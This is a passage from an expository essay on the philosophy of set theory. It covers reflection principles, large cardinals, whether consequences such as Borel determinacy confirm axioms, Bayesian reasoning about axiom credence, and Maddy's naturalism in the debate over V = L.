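| Choice | For any set of non-empty, non-overlapping sets, some set has exactly one member in common with each | Not derivable |

Replacement does not follow, because the assigned sets may form at later and later stages, with no stage after all of them. Suppose the process ran through stages 0, 1, 2, …, ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, … and then ended. The resulting sets would satisfy every other axiom in the table, but the values of the rule that assigns to each number n the set of everything formed before stage ω + n would not form a set. Boolos's informal description continues well past this point, but the formal theory guarantees only one stage that, like ω, comes after infinitely many others without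 directly following any of them. *Believing the Axioms. I* (Maddy, 1988) quotes Boolos's extrinsic justification for accepting Replacement, which is that it has "many desirable consequences and (apparently) no undesirable ones".

Whether the iterative conception justifies Choice depends on what "all possible collections" means. A set with one member from each of the given sets would contain only things that already exist, so if it forms at all, it forms early enough. But Boolos's axioms guarantee only the collections that some condition defines, and often no condition defines a suitable one. According to Maddy, defenders of the iterative conception seem to justify Choice more by a general realism about sets than by the stages.

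Boolos later argued that a second conception justifies the missing axioms. On this conception, things form a set unless there are as many of them as there are sets. Replacement follows at once, because replacing the members of a set cannot increase their number. *Boolos on the justification of set theory* (2007) disputes that the second conception justifies the missing axioms any better than the first. The second conception also makes Power Set harder to justify, since a small set might have very many subsets.

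Maddy doubts that even the derivable axioms come from the concept of set alone. People now take the infinite stage as part of the picture, but they would hardly do so if Cantor had not gambled on infinite sets and shown how useful they are. If Maddy is right, the success of the axioms helped shape the concept that now seems to justify them.

### Reflection

Set-theoretic reflection is another way to derive axioms from the concept, and differs from the principles of the same name that express trust in a theory. Cantor thought of the universe of sets as absolutely infinite, beyond any full description. If no description singles out the universe, then anything true of it is already true at some stage. Write V for the universe and V₍α₎ for the collection of sets that form before stage α. Reflection then has the form:

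if φ is true in V, then φ is true in V₍α₎ for some α.

Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that every axiom of infinity should ultimately follow from the indefinability of V.

How much follows depends on which statements φ one reflects. The simplest case uses formulas that quantify only over sets. For each such formula, there are arbitrarily late stages α at which V₍α₎ agrees with V about whether the formula holds of the sets in V₍α₎. McCallum notes in *Intrinsically Justified Reflection Principles* (2014) that this principle is equivalent to ZF, given Extensionality, Separation and Foundation.

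Infinity follows from reflection. Every set is a member of some set, so by reflection this is also true in some V₍α₎ that contains the empty set. The empty set then belongs to some x₁ in V₍α₎, which belongs to some x₂ in V₍α₎, and so on. Foundation rules out loops, so these sets are all different, and V₍α₎ is an infinite set.

For Replacement, suppose a rule assigns a set F(x) to each member x of a set a. Choose a V₍α₎ that contains a and agrees with V about whether F(x) exists and which set it is. For each x in a, F(x) exists in V, so V₍α₎ contains a set that satisfies the definition of F(x) there. Because V₍α₎ and V agree about which set is F(x), this set is F(x). So all the values are in V₍α₎, and Separation collects them into a set.

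Azriel Lévy proved in 1960 that ZF implies every instance of the reflection principle. The principle therefore adds no theorems to ZF, but it gives a reason to accept Replacement, which the stages alone did not. In *The Search for New Axioms* (2003), Koellner considers reflection the most successful of three ways to justify the standard axioms.

### From inaccessible to Mahlo cardinals

To go beyond ZFC, one lets φ mention classes, which are arbitrary collections of sets, including those too large to be sets. Reflecting φ to stage α changes "every class" to "every subset of V₍α₎" and replaces any particular class with the set of its members in V₍α₎.

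Bagaria and Ternullo (2023), in *Intrinsic Justification for Large Cardinals and Structural Reflection*, explain how reflection implies that inaccessible cardinals exist. The universe contains an infinite set and the power set of each of its sets, and every function from a set to the ordinals, definable or not, is bounded. By reflection, all of this is true at some stage κ, so κ is inaccessible.

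We can now reflect the same facts together with the existence of κ, which gives a second inaccessible cardinal above κ. Repeating this shows that there is no largest inaccessible cardinal. Reflecting that result gives an inaccessible cardinal that is a limit of smaller inaccessible cardinals.

Reflection also yields Mahlo cardinals, which are larger still. Let C be a class of ordinals that has no upper bound and contains every ordinal that its members approach from below. If we reflect the facts used for inaccessibility together with the fact that C has no upper bound, we get an inaccessible κ that members of C approach from below, so κ belongs to C. Every such class therefore contains an inaccessible cardinal. Reflecting this fact gives a stage at which it also holds, and that stage is a Mahlo cardinal.

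The next cardinals in the series are the weakly compact ones, which Gödel had listed in his footnote among the doubtful cases. McCallum reports that set theorists later proved that these are exactly the cardinals that satisfy a certain form of reflection, and that some came to see this as part of an intrinsic justification. The theorem strengthened the argument that the axiom asserting their existence belongs to the concept of set.

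### Does the concept of set include classes?

Koellner doubts that the iterative conception supports reflection for statements about classes. If the universe is a completed whole, there are no sets beyond it, so it is hard to say what the classes are. If it is never complete, any "whole" we can speak of is some V₍α₎. Classes make sense there, but it is no longer clear why reflection should hold. Ralf Schindler argued in 1994 that even the weakest reflection principle that yields large cardinals needs classes whose definitions refer to all classes, and concluded that anyone who rejects such classes has no justification for believing in large cardinals.

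Tait tried to avoid the problem by building the universe from below. If some statement distinguishes the level we have reached from every earlier level, that level cannot be the whole universe, so we add another. Tait holds that there must also be a level at which this process is complete, and that reflection holds there. Koellner objects that this style of argument proves too much. We could equally decide to add levels until we reach a supercompact cardinal (one far above the Mahlo cardinals), or even a cardinal of the inconsistent kind that Reinhardt proposed, and conclude that such a cardinal exists. McCallum replies that only a description of the current level counts as a reason to continue. Koellner finds it hard to see a principled way to separate the acceptable reasons from the rest.

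### Koellner's limit

Reinhardt noticed that the obvious way to get stronger axioms, reflecting statements about collections of classes, leads to a contradiction. McCallum gives a short proof due to Tait. Let A be the collection that contains, for each ordinal β, the class of ordinals below β. For every class in A, some ordinal is larger than all its members. When we reflect this statement to stage α, we cut each class in A down to its members in V₍α₎. If β is greater than α, the class of ordinals below β becomes the class of all ordinals below α, and no ordinal in V₍α₎ is larger than all of them. The statement is therefore true in the universe but false at every stage.

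Tait responded by restricting the statements to be reflected, roughly to those that never assert that two classes differ or that a class lies outside a collection. Koellner proved that Tait's principles are either inconsistent or weak. The weak ones are consistent if a certain kind of Erdős cardinal exists. This is a cardinal κ such that, however one divides the finite subsets of κ into two groups, κ has an infinite subset X for which any two finite subsets of X of the same size fall in the same group.

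Such cardinals can exist in Gödel's constructible universe L, so the consistent principles are compatible with V = L, the axiom that every set is constructible. They therefore cannot refute CH, which is true in L, or prove that every projective set has a well-defined length, which is false in L. They also cannot prove CH, because forcing can make CH false while the principles remain true. When the indefinability of V is made precise in this way, not all axioms of infinity follow from it, contrary to Gödel's hope.

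### Stronger principles

Koellner's theorems cover particular families of principles, and he challenged others to find a stronger one that the iterative conception justifies. Philip Welch and Leon Horsten, who treat classes as real parts of the universe, proposed that there is a truth-preserving map from some V₍κ₎, with all its subsets, to V, with all its classes. This implies projective determinacy, an axiom about infinite games that conflicts with V = L. In *Absolute Infinity*, they argue that Cantor's view of the universe motivates stronger reflection principles than Ernst Zermelo's, which allows only weak ones.

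*A Strong Reflection Principle* (Roberts 2017) starts from the idea that whatever is true of all things of some kind is also true of a set-sized collection of them. The contradiction above arose from cutting classes down to fit an earlier stage, but Roberts leaves them whole. The resulting principle implies that there are unboundedly many 1-extendible cardinals, which are larger than measurable cardinals. McCallum showed that a natural strengthening of the principle yields supercompact cardinals.

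Bagaria and Ternullo object that these proposals need more than the iterative conception provides, because on that conception the universe and its classes are never complete. They favor structural reflection, which Bagaria developed. A structure is a set with some relations on it, such as a network of points and links. Structural reflection states that for every definable class C of structures of the same type, there is a stage α such that for every structure A in C, some B in C forms before stage α and has a truth-preserving map into A. If C must have a definition of the simplest kind they consider, the principle is equivalent to the existence of a supercompact cardinal. Bagaria and Ternullo conjecture that every known large cardinal axiom is equivalent to some version of structural reflection.

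This principle mentions only definable classes and maps between sets, so it avoids Schindler's objection. But Bagaria and Ternullo answer "yes and no" to whether the concept of set justifies it. The iterative conception explains how structures form, but not why there should be truth-preserving maps between them. They suggest that the principle might instead have what Charles Parsons calls intrinsic plausibility, meaning that it strikes people as true although the arguments for it are indirect or rest on premises no more evident than the principle itself. Intrinsic plausibility is a reason for some confidence, but a much weaker one than following from the concept of set.

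These stronger principles would not settle CH either. Dana Scott proved in 1961 that V = L is false if a measurable cardinal exists, but in 1967 Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that forcing can make CH true or false while keeping a measurable cardinal measurable. The argument extends to all the familiar large cardinal axioms.

### Disagreement about the concept

Experts also disagree about axioms that most textbooks take for granted. In conversations that Wang recorded, Gödel defended Power Set by saying that we intuitively understand the process of selecting members from a set. Feferman argued that the notion of an arbitrary set is inherently vague, and that we cannot sharpen it without changing what it is supposed to be about. He directed this argument at CH, but Power Set relies on the same notion because it gathers all arbitrary subsets of a set. The picture of stages cannot resolve the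 disagreement, since it assumes that "all possible collections" already has a definite meaning. Muñoz Pérez, who sides with Gödel, describes the dispute as a clash between contradictory beliefs.

Gödel's own judgments changed too. In 1938 he wrote that V = L seemed to complete the axioms of set theory in a natural way. About a year later he thought it was probably absolutely undecidable. Later, in a footnote to the essay on Cantor's problem, he wrote that only a principle that makes the universe as large as possible seems to fit the concept of set, and V = L does the opposite. He had learned more mathematics in the meantime, but nobody had refuted V = L from the standard axioms.

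In an unpublished lecture from around 1961, Gödel proposed to clarify such concepts using phenomenology, Edmund Husserl's method of closely examining how we use our concepts. His example of success was Alan Turing's analysis of computation, which made the vague idea of a mechanical procedure precise. But several independent definitions of computability proved to be equivalent, and nothing similar has happened for "arbitrary set", which makes the comparison less encouraging.

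Muñoz Pérez defends a modest version of Gödel's program, in which analyzing our basic concepts can keep revealing new properties of them but may never decide CH. The analysis could also introduce new basic notions, such as the randomness in Chris Freiling's argument about darts. Wang knew of no conspicuous case in which the method had led to a definite new axiom. Muñoz Pérez also accepts that analysis might split the concept of set into two incompatible ones, and CH could then follow from one and its negation from the other.

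## Can an axiom be confirmed by its consequences?

Gödel thought that mathematicians could test an axiom by its consequences, much as scientists accept a theory when its predictions come true. The method would be most useful for axioms that the concept of set does not clearly support. Bertrand Russell had proposed something similar forty years earlier.

### Russell's regressive method

On 9 March 1907, Russell read a paper to the Cambridge Mathematical Club about what he called the regressive method. Mathematicians usually lay down premises and deduce consequences from them. Russell considered this the right way to present a subject, but usually not the order in which people come to know it. A page of notes on the paper, *The epistemological priority of mathematical principles typically precedes their logical priority*, quotes his explanation that people overlook the difference because most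 of the traditional premises, except Euclid's axiom of parallels, happen to be very obvious. The premises behind those premises are less obvious, and there mathematics starts to look like the other sciences. For problems of this kind, Russell's *The Philosophical Importance Of Mathematical Logic* recommends starting from the results and working back to the premises.

*Principia Mathematica*, which Russell wrote with Alfred North Whitehead, takes more than 300 pages to reach the theorem behind 1 + 1 = 2. Its readers were already certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so the derivation is a reason to believe the premises rather than the conclusion. Whitehead and Russell defended one of their less obvious axioms this way, writing that many propositions that are almost impossible to doubt follow from it, that nothing that is probably false follows from it, and that they knew of no equally plausible way those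 propositions could be true if the axiom were false.

True consequences are not enough to confirm an axiom, because inconsistent axioms have them too. Frege derived the basic laws of arithmetic from axioms that Russell later showed to be inconsistent.

### Gödel's verifiable consequences

In 1944, Gödel endorsed Russell's comparison of axioms to laws of nature and of evident mathematical facts to sense perceptions (quoted in Chaitin's *Two philosophical applications of algorithmic information theory*). In his 1947 essay on Cantor's problem, Gödel described an axiom's success more exactly, in terms of its verifiable consequences. These can be proved without the axiom, but the axiom makes their proofs much simpler and easier to find. Ideally, it also allows a single proof to replace many different ones.

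Gödel's example was the theory of the real numbers, which some critics of classical mathematics rejected. Number theorists often use this theory to prove facts about whole numbers, and then find longer proofs that avoid it. The most famous case is the prime number theorem, which states that there are about n/ln n primes below n. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896 using functions of complex numbers. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs without them in 1948, soon after Gödel's essay.

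According to Gödel, the simplest way to test an axiom is to take one of its arithmetical consequences and check it by computation for every number up to any chosen limit. He also imagined an axiom that had so many verifiable consequences, and yielded such powerful methods for solving problems, that mathematicians would have to accept it just as physicists accept a well-established theory.

### Which facts can serve as evidence?

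Russell's method needs mathematical facts that can serve as observations. Self-evidence is a poor way to choose them. Koellner suggests that if we kept only what all mathematicians find self-evident, we might be left with little more than a weak arithmetic without induction. Mathematicians agree much more about whether one statement is more evident than another, so Koellner uses that comparison instead.

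One of Koellner's examples is a game in which Hercules fights a hydra, represented by a finite tree. Each time he cuts off a head, the hydra grows new copies of the branch that held it, more with each cut. The Hydra Theorem states that Hercules eventually wins, whatever order he cuts in. Computer simulations show the hydra growing enormously, and Koellner expects anyone who watches one to be amazed that Hercules must win. The proof assigns each hydra an ordinal below ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof, so that every cut lowers the ordinal. Someone who understands these ordinals can see fairly directly that they cannot decrease forever. Koellner therefore considers this claim about ordinals more evident than the Hydra Theorem, although the two are about equally strong.

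A critic could say that such rankings only reflect mathematical training, which is why Koellner proposes trying the examples on people without that training. A more serious problem is that even the most evident axioms become less evident as theories get stronger. Koellner suggests supporting these axioms with consequences that are plausible in their own right. But plausible statements can turn out to be false. It once seemed plausible that no continuous curve passes through every point of a square, and that nobody could cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into a larger ball. Mathematicians refuted both claims, the second with the help of the axiom of choice. Gödel's verifiable consequences are safer evidence because they can be proved without the axiom they support.

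### Borel determinacy

Donald Martin collected examples of successful predictions in his essay "Mathematical Evidence". John Steel summarises several of them in a contribution to *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (Feferman, Friedman and colleagues, 2000). The best known concerns infinite games. Players I and II take turns naming whole numbers forever, and player I wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a fixed set A of infinite sequences. The game is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins however the opponent plays.

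In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart proved that the game is determined if A is open, meaning that every sequence in A has a finite beginning that already guarantees it is in A. Suppose player I has no winning strategy. Then whatever player I plays, player II has a reply after which player I still has none, since otherwise player I would have had a winning strategy from the start. If player II always chooses such a reply, the game never reaches a position where player I's victory is guaranteed. But player I can win only by reaching such a position, so player II wins.

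Gale and Stewart asked whether the same is true of every Borel set, meaning any set built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and combining countably many sets. The answer came slowly, as Maddy (1988) recounts in *Believing the Axioms. II*. Philip Wolfe settled the second level of the Borel sets in 1955, Morton Davis the third in 1964 and Jeff Paris the fourth in 1972, and by then the proofs were "fiendishly complex".

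Martin had meanwhile handled all the levels together by assuming a large cardinal axiom. A measurable cardinal is an uncountable size κ for which one can classify every subset of κ as large or small so that exactly one of each set and its complement is large, single points are small, and the overlap of fewer than κ large sets is large. In 1970 Martin proved that if a measurable cardinal exists, every game in a class that includes all the Borel games is determined. In 1975 he proved the result for Borel games in ZFC alone. If ZFC had instead proved that some Borel game is not determined, it would have refuted the existence of measurable cardinals.

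The proof in ZFC is more complicated, as Gödel's definition requires. It iterates the power set operation ℵ₁ times, and Harvey Friedman showed that any proof needs some assumption of this kind. Borel determinacy in turn has a verified consequence. It immediately implies that, for any two Borel sets, a continuous function reduces membership in one of them to membership in the other or in the other's complement. Alain Louveau and Jean Saint Raymond later proved this in second-order arithmetic, which is far weaker than ZFC.

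### The cone theorem

Another of Martin's examples comes from the theory of computation. One infinite sequence computes another if a program that can look up terms of the first can print the second. Two sequences are equivalent if each computes the other. The cone above a sequence s is the set of sequences that compute s. Suppose that whenever A contains a sequence, it also contains every equivalent sequence. Then, by Martin's cone theorem, if the game for A is determined, either A or its complement contains a cone.

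To prove it, suppose that player I has a winning strategy, written out as a sequence s. Take any sequence y that computes s. Let II play the terms of y in order while I follows the strategy, and call the resulting sequence x. Since I wins, x is in A. x computes y, because y consists of every second term of x. y also computes x, because y computes s, which determines I's replies to II's moves. So x and y are equivalent, and y is in A too. Hence A contains the cone above s. If II has the winning strategy, the same argument shows that the complement of A contains a cone.

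The theorem is surprising because it implies that any such property, if its game is determined, is either true of all sequences above some point or false of all of them. One can test this on particular properties, and Steel reports that direct constructions prove some cases. One such construction is older than the theorem. For a sequence y, let y′ be the sequence that records which programs halt when they can look up terms of y. In 1957 Richard Friedberg showed that every sequence that computes the answers to the ordinary halting problem is equivalent to y′ for some y, so the property of being equivalent to some y′ is true throughout a cone. If a simple property had kept switching between true and false, it would have refuted the assumption that its game is determined.

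### A Bayesian calculation

Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much such successes could matter. Suppose a person has credence 0.3 in an axiom and then learns that five of its consequences are true. Each was certain to be true if the axiom is true and had probability 0.5 if it is false. If the five are independent, the person's new credence is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5⁵) = 0.3 / 0.321875 ≈ 0.93.

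This is a large increase, but the mathematical examples do not fit the assumptions well. Borel determinacy is a theorem of ZFC, so a reasoner who knew everything that follows from ZFC would have given it probability 1 from the start, whether or not measurable cardinals exist. That reasoner would learn nothing from Martin's 1975 proof and would stay at 0.3. The calculation makes sense only for someone who does not know everything that ZFC proves. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so it does not describe such a person.

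The consequences may also depend on one another. Borel determinacy implies both the cone theorem for Borel sets and Louveau and Saint Raymond's result, so anyone who already knows that Borel games are determined should not count these as two further successes. If one of the five consequences in the calculation implied the other four, the new credence would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46.

Another difficulty is that the consequences used to test an axiom are a biased sample. Mathematicians look for a proof without the new axiom when they expect to find one, and consequences that nobody can settle are not counted. This bias is milder than in experimental science, where failed tests often go unpublished, because anyone who refuted a consequence in ZFC would have disproved the axiom and would be eager to publish. But inconsistent axioms can go undetected for a while and even give correct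 results. Koellner describes how, in 1979, W. Hugh Woodin derived projective determinacy from hypotheses that contradict the axiom of choice and now appear to be inconsistent even without it. Set theorists later derived the same conclusion from much weaker large cardinal axioms.

Shorter proofs are also weaker evidence for an axiom than they seem. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that adding any independent statement α to a theory like ZFC drastically shortens the proofs of some existing theorems. For example, if "α or φ" is a theorem that is hard to prove, it becomes trivial once α is an axiom. Adding the negation of α also shortens some proofs, so CH and its negation both have this effect. Theorems of the form "α or φ" are artificial, however, and Steel notes that general results of this kind do not guarantee shorter proofs of anything mathematically interesting. Borel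 determinacy is interesting, so it is better evidence than the mere existence of shorter proofs.

### Equal predictions

Even if the successes were independent and fairly chosen, they might support only the claim that the axiom is consistent. Suppose ZFC plus a new axiom A proves a statement φ that ZFC can settle. If ZFC refuted φ, then ZFC + A would be inconsistent. So if ZFC + A is consistent, ZFC must prove φ, whether or not A is true. We would therefore expect every verifiable consequence in Gödel's sense to hold even if A were merely consistent with ZFC.

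The same is true of predictions about computation. If ZFC + A is consistent, all the checkable-instance statements it proves are true, because a counterexample would produce a contradiction. For more complicated arithmetical statements, one can replace A by the claim that the arithmetical theorems of ZFC + A are true. Steel pointed out in 2000 that Con(ZFC) even implies a prediction about the physical world, that nobody would derive a contradiction from ZFC in the next 20 years, and nobody has. But this success supports the consistency of ZFC, and supports the truth of its axioms only to the extent that consistency does.

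We can see the effect by splitting the 0.7 in the calculation into the person's credence of 0.4 that the axiom is consistent but not true and 0.3 that it is inconsistent. Suppose each of the five consequences has probability 0.5 only if the axiom is inconsistent.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The axiom is true | 0.300 | 0.423 |
| The axiom is consistent but not true | 0.400 | 0.564 |
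| The axiom is inconsistent | 0.300 | 0.013 |

Credence in consistency rises from 0.7 to about 0.99, but credence in the axiom rises only to 0.42. Credence in the axiom can never exceed 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, however many consequences the person verifies, because the evidence does not change the ratio between the first two rows. This case does not meet Whitehead and Russell's requirement that there be no equally plausible way for the consequences to be true.

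CH is an extreme case, since neither it nor its negation can fail such a test unless ZFC is inconsistent. In Koellner's terms, verified consequences help with the problem of consistency but not the problem of selection.

### Replies to the objection

In the 2000 exchange, Solomon Feferman raised the objection against Friedman's argument that mathematics needs large cardinals. Friedman had found statements about whole numbers that can be proved with certain large cardinal axioms but not in ZFC alone. Feferman replied that these statements require only the 1-consistency of the axioms, which means that whenever ZFC with these axioms proves that a program halts, the program does halt. Someone could accept that the axioms are 1-consistent without accepting that the cardinals exist.

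Steel calls this move "the instrumentalist dodge" and compares it to saying that there are no electrons but that ordinary objects behave as if there were. One could accept V = L and add that there is a model of ZFC with a measurable cardinal. This theory implies that there are no measurable cardinals, since they contradict V = L, but it keeps all their arithmetical consequences. Steel considers the move empty unless its supporters have another way to find arithmetical truths, because otherwise they would go on doing the same mathematics as before.

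The comparison with electrons is effective against someone who says that the cardinals do not exist but that arithmetic behaves as if they did. It is less effective against someone who believes only that the axiom is consistent, because the axiom's consistency is always at least as probable as its truth. Feferman doubts that there is any fact about whether the cardinals exist, so he has no reason to say that they do not.

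Steel also asks how Feferman would decide whether the large cardinal axioms are 1-consistent. This question is harder for Feferman, who justifies the use of some strong theories by proving that they add no new theorems to an already accepted weaker theory. Much of the mathematics used in science can be justified this way from PA. But large cardinal axioms add new arithmetical theorems, so no such proof is possible for them. Feferman's confidence in the arithmetical theorems of ZFC rests on the picture of sets forming in stages, which he admits is not a philosophically satisfactory justification.

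Friedman replies that accepting an axiom is more natural than accepting only those of its consequences that have a certain logical form, and that proofs from the axiom are far more direct. Feferman agrees, but denies that this makes the axiom necessary. Convenience is a reason to work with the axiom, but it doesn't change the ratio in the table unless convenient axioms are more likely to be true.

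Koellner looks for evidence that would separate an axiom from its rivals. In physics, different theories can fit the same data, but in set theory, an axiom's consequences sometimes imply the axiom. Woodin proved that, for a large class of definable sets of real numbers, certain attractive consequences of determinacy together imply determinacy. Any rival theory with all these consequences must therefore also imply determinacy for that class. But ZFC cannot prove these consequences, so they are not verifiable in Gödel's sense, and they support determinacy only if there are separate grounds for believing them.

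## Is fruitfulness evidence of truth, or only a reason to use an axiom?

Mathematicians also favor axioms for what they make possible. A fruitful axiom provides new methods, solves old problems or connects fields that seemed unrelated. An axiom can have correct consequences without being fruitful. For example, adding 1 + 1 = 2 to ZFC as an axiom would introduce no errors, but nobody could do anything new with it.

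Barton, Ternullo and Venturi (2020), in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, give an example involving braids, which are finite arrangements of intertwined strands. According to one very strong large cardinal axiom, there are truth-preserving maps from some stage of the universe of sets into itself. These maps can be combined, and the resulting algebra, unexpectedly, also applies to braids. Patrick Dehornoy, building on work by Richard Laver and others, used this algebra to study braids.

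We cannot measure an axiom's fruitfulness by the number of theorems it yields, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. Once someone has found the contradiction, each proof takes only a few lines. So fruitfulness can count in favor of a theory only if there is separate evidence that the theory is consistent. Maddy describes a rule of thumb, "one step back from disaster", that axioms should be as strong as possible without leading to a contradiction.

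### Judging axioms by the goals of mathematics

In *Naturalism in Mathematics* (1997), Penelope Maddy developed the best-known account of why fruitfulness matters. McBride (2004), in *Is Maddy's Naturalism a Defensible View of Mathematics?*, traces it to Quine, who wrote that science is "not answerable to any supra-scientific tribunal". Maddy extends this to mathematics. On her view, philosophers can describe mathematicians' goals and work out which methods serve those goals, but they have no authority to overrule them. An axiom is then justified if adopting it is the best way to achieve those goals.

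On this account, set theory's main purpose is to provide a single setting for all of mathematics. Every mathematical object can be represented by a set, and mathematicians can settle whether something exists, or whether a statement has a proof, by answering the corresponding question about sets. Maddy derives two maxims from this purpose. "Unify" means seeking one theory for all of mathematics, and "maximize" means seeking a theory that allows as many kinds of mathematical structure as possible.

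Mary Tiles objects that it is circular to justify the foundations of mathematics by the theorems they are supposed to support. Maddy replies that this would be circular only if the axioms were meant to make the theorems more certain, which she does not claim. In her view, the axioms have other benefits, such as organizing knowledge and exposing inconsistencies.

The maxims leave room for disagreement. McBride reports that "maximize" takes priority when the two conflict, but de Ceglie (2018), in *A naturalist justification of the Generic Multiverse with a core*, argues that together they favor a framework with many universes of sets. The philosopher Alan Baker points out that axioms can be powerful because they limit what exists. V = L, the axiom that every set is constructible, is the clearest example, and Maddy chose it as her test case.

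### The case for V = L

V = L is simple, and adding it to ZF cannot create a contradiction that was not already there. It also settles most of the questions that set theorists have shown to be independent of ZFC. For example, it implies CH and the corresponding claim about every larger infinite set, and it refutes Suslin's hypothesis, a conjecture about which properties single out the real number line among ordered sets. Joel David Hamkins's *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011) credits V = L with great explanatory force, since set theorists first proved many statements consistent with ZFC by showing that they hold in L.

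V = L is much less helpful with vertical independence. It does not settle whether there is an inaccessible cardinal, for instance.

Most set theorists reject the axiom, though Quine favored it for its economy, and Maddy's 1988 survey cites the set theorist Keith Devlin among those sympathetic to it.

### Why most set theorists reject it

*A multiverse perspective on the axiom of constructibility* (Hamkins 2012) distinguishes several objections to the axiom. One is that there is no reason to expect every set to be constructible. Saharon Shelah asked, "Why the hell should it be true?"

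Another objection is that V = L gives the wrong answers. A well-ordering is an ordering in which every non-empty subset has a first member. The axiom of choice implies that the real numbers have a well-ordering, but the proof does not define one. V = L implies that some well-ordering of the reals can be built from a Borel set in a few steps, by taking projections and complements. According to Maddy, many set theorists find this implausible because ZFC proves that no Borel set well-orders any uncountable set of reals. The strength of this argument from consequences depends on how far one trusts these judgments of plausibility.

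Hamkins thinks a third objection is decisive, namely that V = L rules out measurable cardinals and everything stronger. Set theorists do not want an axiom that prevents them from using their strongest theories. In John Steel's version of this argument, a set theorist who accepts large cardinals can understand everything a believer in V = L says by reading "every set" as "every constructible set". Steel holds that there is no translation in the other direction, so V = L "just prevents us from asking as many questions".

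Maddy's version concerns structures. If measurable cardinals exist, there is a set of whole numbers, called 0♯ ("zero sharp"), that is not in L. The whole numbers in their usual order, with the members of 0♯ marked, form a structure that has no copy in L, not even one built from other objects. If L had a copy, one could recover 0♯ within L by counting along the copy and noting which positions were marked. So adopting V = L means giving up a kind of structure that the rival theory provides.

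### A formal definition of "restrictive"

Any axiom excludes something, so Maddy needed to explain why V = L is restrictive in a way that other axioms are not. For example, the axiom that there is a measurable cardinal excludes the possibility that every set is constructible. In *V=L and Maximize*, a paper from a 1995 conference, she proposed a formal definition. In slightly simplified form, for theories S and T that include ZFC:

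1. S fairly interprets T if S proves that the axioms of T are true in some definable part of the universe. This part must contain all the members of its members, and either every ordinal or exactly those below some inaccessible cardinal.
2. S maximizes over T if S fairly interprets T and proves that this part is not the whole universe.
3. S strongly maximizes over T if S maximizes over T, the two theories contradict each other, and no consistent extension of T maximizes over S unless S also maximizes over that extension.
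4. T is restrictive if some consistent theory strongly maximizes over it.

Let T be ZFC + V = L, let S be ZFC with a measurable cardinal, and suppose that S is consistent. S maximizes over T, because the axioms of T are true in L and S proves that L is not the whole universe. S and T also contradict each other. If every set is constructible, the only parts of the universe that meet the first condition are L itself and the part of L below an inaccessible cardinal. V = L is true in both, so neither contains a measurable cardinal, and no consistent extension of T can maximize over S. V = L is therefore restrictive, as Maddy wanted.

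But the definition also counts as restrictive some theories that hardly anyone would describe that way. Hamkins considers the theory that there are inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal, which Maddy regards as unrestrictive. A cardinal κ is worldly if the sets formed before stage κ are a model of ZFC, and every inaccessible cardinal is worldly. A rival theory says that there is a measurable cardinal with no worldly cardinal above it. If we cut the rival's universe off at the measurable cardinal, we get a universe with inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal, so the rival maximizes over the first theory. The first theory cannot maximize over the rival, because any suitable part of its universe has worldly cardinals above every ordinal, which the rival rules out. So the definition counts the first theory as restrictive because of a rival that allows no worldly cardinals above a certain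 point.

Steel and Benedikt Löwe found other examples. Löwe showed that ZFC counts as restrictive under the definition, because a theory without the axiom of choice maximizes over it. Maddy dismissed some troublesome rivals as "dud" theories, such as ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). Hamkins replies that the theory with a ceiling is not an obvious dud, since forcing can produce such a universe from any universe with a measurable cardinal. Dismissing the theory as restrictive would assume the notion that the definition was supposed to explain.

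The result also depends on which translations between theories one allows. Luca Incurvati and Löwe's *Restrictiveness relative to notions of interpretation* (2016) defines restrictiveness in a way that leaves this choice open. Neil Barton argues that large cardinal axioms are themselves restrictive under one precise definition of "maximize". The intuitive complaint against V = L is easy to understand, but nobody has found a neutral test that V = L fails and its rivals pass.

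### Can a believer in V = L keep the rest of set theory?

Hamkins also argues that V = L need not restrict set theorists. A transitive model is a collection of sets that contains all the members of its members and in which "is a member of" has its ordinary meaning. If a theory belongs to L, as any theory whose axioms a computer can list does, then L contains a transitive model of it if and only if the full universe does. This follows from Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem, which applies because "this theory has a transitive model" is a simple enough statement. So if there is a transitive model of ZFC with a measurable cardinal, there is one in L.

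This gives a believer in V = L a translation of the kind that Steel thought impossible. When a large cardinal theorist asserts ψ, the believer can read it as "there is a transitive model of ZFC + ψ". Inside that model, the believer can follow all the theorist's arguments and constructions. Hamkins notes that the translated claim has slightly higher consistency strength than ψ, but that nearly everyone willing to entertain ψ would entertain it too.

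Hamkins goes further, noting that every countable transitive set, even one that is a model of ZFC with many large cardinals, belongs to some larger model in which V = L is true. The larger model may contain extra "ordinals" beyond the real ones, and at those stages it can construct sets such as 0♯ that are not in the real L. Hamkins suggests that our whole universe might similarly be a small part of a taller one in which every set is constructible. He has shown that the argument from "maximize" needs the assumption that the ordinals form a single completed totality. The argument fails on his view, but someone who makes that assumption can reject his suggestion.

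The translation has a drawback even for someone who does not believe in taller universes. ZFC + V = L does not prove that there is a transitive model with a measurable cardinal, so a believer in V = L must add this as another axiom. The reasons for thinking the new axiom consistent come from work on large cardinals. The believer can keep most of the mathematics, but the resulting theory is less simple and less safe than ZFC + V = L.

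### Thin Realism and Arealism

"Maximize" gives a reason to work in one theory instead of another, but that reason may not be evidence that the preferred theory is true. Maddy uses the name Robust Realism for the view that sets exist independently of mathematicians, as planets exist independently of astronomers. If this view is right, the universe of sets might be small and orderly, as V = L implies, however inconvenient that would be. A Robust Realist therefore needs some reason to think that the universe of sets matches what mathematicians find useful.

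Maddy's *Defending the Axioms* (2011) considers two alternatives. According to Thin Realism, sets exist, but they are just the things that set theory describes. They have no hidden nature that could make the methods of set theory misleading, so fruitfulness is evidence of truth. On this view, CH is either true or false, although mathematicians might never discover or appreciate the axiom that would settle it.

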